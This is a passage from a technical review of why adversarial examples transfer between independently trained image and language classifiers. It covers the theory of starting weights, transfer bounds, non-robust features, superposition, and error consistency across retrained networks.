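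This direction is the same across inputs but depends entirely on the starting weights. Two networks with separately drawn starting weights have independent random directions in ℓ dimensions, and the cosine between them typically has magnitude 1/√ℓ. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 components capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those components, ℓ would be 2,856 and the cosine about 0.019. Under the linear model of transfer, an attack would then need to be about 53 times as long to fool the second network, and half the time it would push that network towards the correct class.

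However, if two training runs share their starting weights and differ only in the order of the data, ŵⱼ and the harmful direction are the same in both. To remove this weakness, a company would have to redraw the starting weights. Whether retraining with a new seed does this depends on what the seed controls, which varies between the experiments described earlier.

Real images fit the assumptions only loosely. The remaining 5% of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies outside the 216-dimensional subspace, so training does adjust the weights there, though perhaps slowly. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so even a pixel that never varies has no weights of its own that training could leave unchanged. The second theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows only about eight hidden units for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Melamed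 and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The first theorem, on the gradient, holds for any width.

### How long the random part lasts

The amount of training explains much of why the networks Frei and colleagues study share a weakness while those Melamed and colleagues study do not. With the loss functions that Frei and colleagues use, the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. The random part of the weights outside the data's subspace stays the same size, so its fraction of the whole shrinks toward zero.

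Li and colleagues point out that the distance from the limit may shrink only as fast as 1/log t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. Ordinary training stops long before then, so it can leave much of the random part in place.

Melamed and colleagues offer two faster ways to reduce it. One is to start from smaller random weights, which shrinks the gradient outside the subspace in proportion. The other is ℓ2 regularisation, also called weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. Training on the data counteracts this pull inside the subspace but not outside it. After T steps, the random part has shrunk by a factor of

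(1 − ηλ)ᵀ,

where η is now the learning rate and λ the strength of the regularisation. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images would leave only 2% of the random part. Ten passes would leave 82%.

He and colleagues trained their networks for only ten passes over the data before splitting perturbations into a shared and a seed-specific part. If the same mechanism operates in deep networks trained with weight decay, longer training would have made the seed-specific part smaller than they measured. Minimal-distance attacks should then transfer more often between networks trained with stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights. An experiment that varied only these settings could test this.

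Melamed and colleagues tested how the starting weights affect robustness in three-layer networks. They used random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main components. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, attacks that could leave the subspace needed larger perturbations, but attacks confined to it were almost unaffected. Weaknesses within the subspace therefore seem to come from something other than the starting weights, and the data are the obvious candidate.

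### Bounds for any two networks

*TRS* gives a more general bound on transfer between any two classifiers F and G, in terms of a few measurable properties. Here transfer means that F and G both classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The probability of transfer is calculated over all images, including those on which the attack fails, so it is lower than the transfer rate used so far.

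For a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε, the upper bound is

(L_F + L_G) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the denominator is positive. L_F and L_G are the two networks' average losses on unmodified images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to a wrong class. B is the greatest length of their loss gradients, and S_max is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input. The number β measures smoothness. Over a distance r, neither gradient may change by more than βr, so a small β means a smooth network.

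The square root in this bound arises because a single step cannot fully follow two gradients that point in different directions. If the cosine between them is S, then for at least one of the networks the step achieves at most a fraction √((1 + S)/2) of what it could achieve by following that network's gradient alone. This fraction is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and about 0.71 when they are at right angles.

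Making the gradients orthogonal therefore lowers the bound only modestly. Suppose that L_F + L_G = 0.4, ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1, and both networks are perfectly smooth (β = 0). The bound is 20% for identical gradients and 17% for orthogonal ones. If the networks are less smooth, with βε² = 1, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 31%, which is higher than the 20% for perfectly smooth networks with identical gradients.

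*TRS* illustrates the problem using two decision boundaries that lie very close together but are at right angles almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be sawtooth lines, where one slopes up at 45 degrees wherever the other slopes down at 45 degrees, and vice versa. If the teeth are 0.05 high, both boundaries stay within 0.05 of the same straight line, so an attack that goes 0.1 past that line fools both networks. Smoothness rules this case out, because the gradient of a smooth network cannot turn through 90 degrees over such a short distance.

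The theorem's conditions must hold for every possible input, so training can only approximate them. The gradients of ReLU networks also jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so strictly speaking no finite β exists for these networks. The bound is better treated as a reason to penalise both gradient similarity and roughness than as a figure that anyone could calculate for a real pair of networks.

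The lower bound for an untargeted attack is

(1 − α) − (e_F + e_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)]/(ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_min).

The attack succeeds on the source F with probability at least 1 − α. The clean errors are e_F and e_G, and S_min is the smallest cosine between the gradients. c_F is roughly the shortest distance any image must move to fool the source, and c_G is roughly the longest distance any image must move to fool the target. Both include an allowance for curvature. ε must exceed c_G. The last term is zero when the gradients are identical and grows as they diverge.

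The formula has the expected form, but it guarantees no transfer between retrained networks. Whenever c_F is no larger than c_G, the third term is at least 1 − α and cancels the first, so the bound is zero or negative. The bound fails in this way even when the target is an exact copy of the source, although every successful attack then transfers. For the bound to be positive, the easiest image to attack on the source must need a longer perturbation than the hardest image to attack on the target. Two networks that differ only in their seed are about equally robust, so they will not meet this condition.

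Another theorem in *TRS* uses no property of the classifiers except their accuracy. Suppose that two classifiers each have a clean error of at most e, and that an attack fools the first with probability 1 − α. Let ρ measure the difference between the distributions of altered and natural images, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The attack then fools the second classifier with probability at least 1 − α − 2e − ρ. With 5% clean error, a 90% success rate on the first classifier and ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 70%. *TRS* presents the result as a reason to expect transfer between any two accurate classifiers.

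But these figures are impossible for adversarial examples in the usual sense, where the true class stays the same. A classifier with a clean error of e can misclassify at most e + ρ of the altered images, or 15% in this case. With that success rate, the formula gives a guarantee of 15% − 10% − 10%, which is below zero, and the same happens for any values of e and ρ. The theorem therefore applies only to attacks that change what many of the images show, and two accurate classifiers would naturally agree about those. Good accuracy on natural images does not by itself imply that two networks share adversarial examples.

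## What separately trained networks learn in common

Accuracy alone does not make two networks share adversarial examples, so the high transfer rates between retrained networks need another explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the explanation lies in the training data, because natural images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Every training run would tend to learn these patterns, whatever its seed, and an attack that reverses them would fool every network that relies on them.

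### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that maps an image x to a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage reliance on useful features that are not robust.

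One mathematical model has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means. If the measurements in each input are uncorrelated, the best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose a visible measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a variance of 1, and a faint one averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. Their weights are then 1 and 40. Adding the faint measurement raises accuracy from 84% to 98.7%, but it also makes the classifier easier to fool. A typical example scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a change of 0.125 in the faint measurement brings that score to zero, the boundary between the classes. On the same example, a classifier that used only the visible measurement would withstand any change smaller than 1. Every training run that finds the best classifier gives the two measurements weights in the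 same ratio, so the same small change fools all the resulting classifiers.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They took a training image, say of a dog, and chose a wrong class, say cat.
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person.
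4. They trained a new network from scratch on a whole set of such images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

In one version, each wrong class was chosen at random. In the other, the wrong classes followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat".

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
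| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule provides better evidence, although its accuracies are lower. With random labels, the altered images may contain a slight visible trace of the class they are labelled with, and a later analysis found that a network could get a little accuracy from such traces. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from what is visible would learn to call dogs cats, which would push its accuracy on normal images below the 10% expected from guessing. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations. Quirks in the first network's weights could not have helped the new network classify normal images, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in natural images of cats.

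The same reasoning should apply to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that then scored higher on normal images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained ordinarily. Five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason. Still, Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the pattern, since a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples of this kind, which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights.

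Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. The new images contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than usual. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, a network trained on those images had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

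### How close two boundaries lie

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to measure how large the shared weakness is. For each MNIST image, they searched for as many perturbations as possible that fooled the source network, were all at right angles to one another, and had an ℓ2 length of at most 5. They then tried each perturbation on a target network of a different design.

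| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of directions that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

A single weakness could produce the figure of about 25 shared dimensions, which comes from the fully connected pair. Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma which implies that, if a boundary is flat and lies at distance d, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach it within a length ε is (ε/d)², rounded down, up to the dimension of the input. When ε is five times d, one flat boundary therefore gives 25 directions, each approaching it at a slant. The count depends heavily on ε, and 5 is a large value for MNIST, where moving about 4 towards the nearest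 image of another class was enough to cross a logistic regression classifier's boundary.

Their measurements of distance are easier to interpret. Starting from a test image and following a network's own adversarial direction, they reached its boundary after an average distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary lay 0.32 from that point, or about 20% of the distance travelled. The two boundaries were also close together in random directions and toward other classes. A gap of 20% would stop most minimal-distance attacks but few fixed-budget ones, which agrees with the low transfer that Katzir and Elovici found on MNIST.

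Whether separately trained classifiers share weaknesses depends on the data. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, although both are accurate and easy to fool. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, moving an image along the difference between the average images of two classes fools many kinds of classifier.

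*PubDef* (2023) looked again for a small shared space, on CIFAR-10, using 264 adversarial examples of the same image made on various source networks. For three randomly chosen images, there was some sign that the perturbations from adversarially trained sources lay mostly in a few dimensions.

### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the adversarial directions of separately trained networks begin to line up much sooner than they should if shared weaknesses came from what the networks learn about the classes. He trained pairs of fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, giving each network its own starting weights and image order. After every batch of 128 images, he computed both networks' adversarial directions on 100 test images and averaged the angles between them.

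Before training, the average angle was almost 90 degrees, as it would be between random directions. After one step it was under 40 degrees, although both networks' accuracy was still at the chance level of 50%. Accuracy began to improve at the third step for one network and at the tenth for the other. BenShmuel saw the same effect in convolutional networks, including a VGG11 that learned to tell goldfish from white sharks.

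He traces the effect to the first layer. After a single SGD step on different batches of 30 images, the average angle between the weight changes of two hidden units was about 74 degrees, whether the units belonged to the same network or to different ones. For random directions, it would be about 89 degrees. The input gradient combines the weights of many units, so if those weights have all moved along a similar line, both networks' gradients turn towards that line.

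BenShmuel reports the correlated changes as an experimental finding, but a two-layer network suggests a reason for them. Its outputs are close to zero at the start, so every image in the first batch pulls on the weights about equally hard. The first step then changes the input gradient by roughly a positive multiple of

Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the images in the batch,

which is the sum of the dog images minus the sum of the cat images if dogs have the label +1. When all pixel values are positive, the images have a large part in common, namely their average brightness. That part cancels only if the batch contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and in a random batch of 128 the numbers typically differ by about 11. Two networks that see quite different images can therefore move along the same line, before either has learned anything about cats or dogs.

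Two networks can be sensitive along a similar line while their gradients point in opposite directions along it. A batch with more dogs pushes the gradient one way, and a batch with more cats pushes it the other way. If the gradients point in opposite directions, an attack on one network makes the other more confident in the right answer. BenShmuel found negative correlations in some cases, but he recorded every angle a above 90 degrees as 180 − a, so his averages don't show whether the gradients point in similar or opposite directions. An average of 40 degrees proves that the networks are sensitive along a similar line, but not that an attack would transfer.

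Using two classes also makes alignment easier, because an attack can only raise one class's score relative to the other's. With ten classes, two networks might be most vulnerable to different wrong classes on the same image, so their adversarial directions would probably agree less.

The effect is strongest with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. On the first step there is no earlier gradient, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate. BenShmuel trained fully connected networks with a learning rate of 0.01. One common initialization method draws the weights of a layer with 3,072 inputs from between −0.018 and 0.018, so a single step would be about as large as a typical starting weight. SGD steps are usually much smaller, and BenShmuel needed higher learning rates to see a clear effect with them.

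He suggests that a large first step could also bring networks closer together in the long run. Convolutional networks trained to tell aeroplanes from cars reached about the same accuracy with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001, but the final angles between their adversarial directions differed greatly. The learning rate affects every step, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the first. The DeepFool results for VGG11 in *TREND* are evidence against his suggestion, since they show less transfer between networks trained with Adam than between those trained with SGD. Early alignment may fade during longer training on ten classes.

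### Features that share directions inside a network

A further explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer with m units can represent more than m features if their directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ its strength, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

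On natural inputs, few features are active at once, so the total interference between them stays small. An attacker can make this interference add up by slightly activating many features in a combination that natural inputs never produce. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. It also suggested that attacks might transfer between networks because correlations in the data influence how features are arranged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) develops the same explanation.

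Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested it in small networks where they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze this list into m < k numbers and then recover the answer. If W is the matrix that does the squeezing and w_s and w_t are the directions of the correct class and a wrong class, the ℓ2 perturbation that most favours the wrong class is proportional to

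Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

An example with three classes shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose two networks both store class 1 in the direction (1, 0) and class 2 in the direction (0, 1), but the first stores class 3 in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the second in (1, −1)/√2. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best change to the three pieces of evidence is proportional to (−1, 1, 0) for the first network and (−1, 1, −1.41) for the second. The cosine between these attacks is 0.71, so part of each attack would work on both networks, and the rest depends on where a network happened to put class 3.

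Rotating all the directions together does not affect the attack, which depends only on the angles between them. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same vulnerability even if their weights are completely different.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied the data in three ways. In the first version, evidence for each class appeared independently; in the second, it appeared in correlated pairs; in the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to appear together. For each version, they trained ten networks from different seeds and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity scores below are for six classes compressed into two numbers.

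| Training data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

How much the seed affects what a network learns depends on the data, at least in these small networks. With independent data, any arrangement that separates the classes is about as good as another, so the seed determines which one the network learns. The seed matters much less with the ring, because the data allow almost no alternative arrangements.

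An independent reproduction confirmed that similarity and transfer both rose with the correlations, although its figures for paired and ring data differed because it used different settings. It also qualifies two of the original findings. Stevinson and colleagues report that PGD perturbations had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with zero for random directions. But most random directions do not fool the network, and in the reproduction's smallest setting, those that did had a cosine of 0.64 with the prediction. The reproduction still found that PGD matched the prediction better. It also found that features that often occur together can collapse onto one direction when space is tight. Stevinson and colleagues expected them to move apart, but the data constrain the arrangement in either case.

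Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the output and five seeds for each layer width. On CIFAR-10, the pattern of angles between class directions was very similar across seeds, with a correlation of 0.99 when the layer had two units and 0.80 when it had ten. Classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, had similar directions. These results are much closer to those for the ring than to those for the independent data.

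But the angles explain attacks best in the least realistic networks. With two units, the correlation between the effects the angles predicted an attack would have on the other classes' scores and the actual effects was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

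In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing that layer. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If stronger weight decay means that the data determine more of the geometry, it should also make retrained networks vulnerable to more of the same attacks. The theory of Melamed and colleagues implies the same prediction for a different reason.

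### Whether robust networks are more alike

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, report that adversarial training makes networks more alike, even across architectures. This is the expected result if networks differ mainly in the fragile features they happen to learn, because adversarial training discourages those features.

Jones and colleagues first had to correct a flaw in the usual method of comparing networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks' activations vary over the same images. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Jones describes one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects their tails. Because most pictures of cats show both, the networks appear similar even though they rely on different features. The team therefore used the inversion technique of Ilyas and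 colleagues to make "inverted" images, which contain only the features one network uses, and showed them to the other network. Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on inverted images. Similarity on inverted images rose as the networks became more robust.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed much the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained each of four architectures with two seeds. Adversarial training raised the similarity between different architectures on CIFAR-10. It also consistently raised the similarity between networks that differed only in their starting weights, a comparison more relevant to a company that retrains one design.

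In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. Robust networks were consistently more alike on inverted images. On ordinary images, they were consistently more alike for the full ImageNet, but not for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. As robustness rose, the networks agreed less often on the class of ordinary images, and their agreement stayed well below what their small differences in accuracy would have allowed.

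The disagreement seems to arise mostly in the final layer, which turns the representation into a class. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new one, most pairs agreed more than the originals had, although the networks lost some accuracy and robustness. The dispute is thus partly about whether features or predictions have to match, since robust networks can extract similar features from an image and still classify it differently.

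In the original PGD tests, fewer attacks transferred between robust networks than between ordinary ones, even though robust networks are more similar to each other. The linear model of transfer explains how both can be true, because the cosine an attack needs in order to transfer grows with the distance to the target's boundary. If the boundary of an ordinary network lies at one eighth of the budget, a cosine of 0.125 is enough, so an attack transfers between networks with a cosine of 0.3. If adversarial training raises the cosine to 0.7 but also pushes the boundaries out to 0.8 of the budget, a direct attack still succeeds, but transfer fails because it now requires a cosine of 0.8.

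The calculation assumes that similar representations mean similar gradients, but none of these similarity measures tests that. On MNIST, the gradients of two networks were less correlated after adversarial training with FGSM. FGSM training may be a special case. Tramèr and colleagues argue that early defences of this kind mostly distorted the gradients and left the boundaries roughly where they were. In their measurements, adversarial training of the target increased the gap between the boundaries only from 0.32 to 0.63. Measuring gradient angles, boundary distances and transfer on the same pairs of PGD-trained networks would test the explanation directly.

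Jones and colleagues found that the features of one robust network overlap asymmetrically with those of ordinary networks of many architectures. Ordinary networks may use much of what robust networks use and add fragile features of their own. Consistent with this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Uncovering Universal Features*, report that adversarial training makes a network a better source of attacks, especially when the network is only slightly robust. Such a network may have dropped the fragile features specific to its seed while keeping those that most networks share. A strongly robust network has dropped the shared fragile features too, which would explain why the robust source in the original PGD tests did so little damage to an ordinary target.

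## Whether retrained networks make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs

Retrained networks may also make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs, which matters even when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a clinic runs two separately trained copies of a classifier and has a doctor review any image they disagree on. The doctor will catch mistakes that only one copy makes, but will never see an image that both misread in the same way.

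### Agreement beyond accuracy

Two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which the classifiers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, that share should be about

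c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that would be possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa and use it to compare human raters. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they fall on exactly the same inputs, and negative when shared errors are rarer than chance would produce.

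Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10% of inputs and are both wrong on 6%. Each is then wrong alone on 4%, so they are both right or both wrong on 92%. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. This value doesn't depend on which wrong answers the classifiers give. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a frog, that counts as agreement, although the clinic's check would catch the error.

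Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on several kinds of unusual image. On 160 images reduced to outlines, the highest κ was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. On the same images, κ was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and the ResNet-50. None of these pairs of networks differed only in their seed, but networks from the same family were more consistent on average, so retrained copies of one design would probably also have a high κ.

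### Independent work and shared errors

Engineers had already tested a similar idea with hand-written software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method depends on the versions failing independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

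Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own failure rate, this would have happened on only about 127 tests.

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so the two would be expected to share less than one failure by chance. κ for this pair is still only 0.51, because κ cannot reach 1 when one program makes more errors than the other.

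About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson also caution that they studied only one application. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

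Uneven difficulty is also enough to make retrained networks share errors. Let q(x) be the chance that a training run with a random seed produces a network that misclassifies input x, and let ē be the average error rate. By the same calculation as for adversarial examples that fool two targets, two retrained networks are both wrong on a share ē² + Var(q) of inputs. The error consistency is then

κ = Var(q) / (ē(1 − ē)).

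The average κ between independently trained networks is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, and 1 only if every training run leads to the same errors. The κ of 0.56 in the earlier example would arise if one input in six had a 60% chance of error and the rest had none. Independent training cannot give a negative κ on average, so a developer who wants networks to share fewer errors than chance would produce has to train them to differ.

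### Changing the seed, the architecture or the data

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies 76.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, with dozens of networks of similar accuracy. For each pair, it measured the share of images that only one of the two classified correctly. The table gives some of these results, the κ they imply, and the accuracy of each pair as an ensemble.

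| Network paired with the ResNet-50 | Its accuracy | Only one correct | Implied κ | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with new starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 (another convolutional network) | 77.3% | 10.3% | 0.71 | 78.5% |
| SimCLR (learns first from unlabelled images) | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
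| CLIP-S (learns from images with text) | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN (learns from other images with text) | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

The ResNet-50 and its retrained copy misclassify the same 19% or so of images, so the copy repeats about 83% of the original's errors. ALIGN repeats only about 53% of them. The 83% and 53% are transfer rates, measured on ordinary images instead of adversarial examples. The copy's rate is far above the few per cent typical of minimal-distance attacks between retrained networks, perhaps because an ordinary misclassified image can lie well past both networks' decision boundaries.

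An ensemble of two networks gains mainly from images that only one of them gets right. The ensemble with the retrained copy reached 77.3% accuracy, and would have reached 80.6% if it had always followed the correct member. The ensemble with ALIGN reached 83.4%, with a maximum of 87.5%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that CLIP-S did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 did better on nature, while retrained copies showed no such specialisation.

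Changing the seed made the least difference, as Hwang and colleagues found for adversarial attacks. Small changes to the training settings had hardly any more effect. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with a little dropout had almost the same κ with the original as the retrained copy did. But the list includes only one retrained copy, and networks trained on other images usually also differed in architecture and training objective.

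### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks that make nearly the same errors on a standard test can still behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test. They distinguish two reasons such networks might fail in use. Sometimes a misleading pattern helps predict the labels in the training data, such as the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions, and every retrained network should learn it. In other cases, the training data are consistent with using any of several patterns, and which one a network uses depends on the seed.

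Much of the evidence comes from networks that share pretrained weights. Pretraining gives a network general knowledge from a large collection of images or text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, all from the same pretrained weights. The experiments varied the following:

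| Networks | Same in every run | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues | Architecture, data and settings | Seed of the whole training run, including starting weights |
| 30 BiT image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuning seed and the method of drawing new starting weights |
| 100 BERT models, D'Amour and colleagues | Architecture and data | Five pretraining seeds, with 20 fine-tuning seeds for each |
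| 100 BERT models, McCoy and colleagues | Pretrained weights | Starting weights of the final classifier and order of the fine-tuning examples |

Only the ResNet-50s are a straightforward case of independent training. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between seeds. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered images.

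Some networks therefore perform better on pixelated images than others, but all 50 perform badly. The average loss of 56 points is more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the variation, but their results also show a large failure that retraining did not remove.

Pairs of these ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9%, and two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong classes, so the higher disagreement there does not mean their errors were less consistent.

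Even on ImageNet, much of the disagreement between two networks comes from images that both get wrong in different ways. In the experiment of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, only one network of a pair is correct on 8.5% of images. The other disagreements, on 7.5% of images, must be cases where both are wrong but give different answers. Both networks are wrong on roughly 20% of images, so they would give the same wrong answer on about 62% of those, and the clinic's check would miss all of these shared errors.

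Larger networks trained on more data disagreed less, but they still disagreed. The BiT classifiers, which started from weights pretrained on many more images, averaged 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and disagreed on 6.4% of images. On low-contrast images, their accuracy averaged 46.2%, and its standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice the standard deviation for the ResNet-50s. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The performance of these classifiers varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

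Some of the variation in accuracy between seeds comes only from which test examples the researchers used. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this from real differences in quality by estimating how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited test set. It describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on recognising paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation in test error was 0.80 points, but the estimated real variation was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the choice of seed did affect its quality.

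### A hundred BERTs

McCoy and colleagues trained their models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and a pair of models gave the same label on 93.1% of examples on average. This implies a κ of at least 0.74. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526. A typical model made about 1,570 errors, so about a third of its errors were on examples that every model got wrong.

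McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the 526 examples arguably have the wrong label in the dataset, so not all of these shared errors are real mistakes by the models. A mislabelled test example makes every good classifier appear to fail in the same way, which raises κ without indicating any shared weakness. Mislabelling could also account for part of the ImageNet figures.

The models differed far more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This often works, but "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On examples with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the models, where guessing would give 50%.

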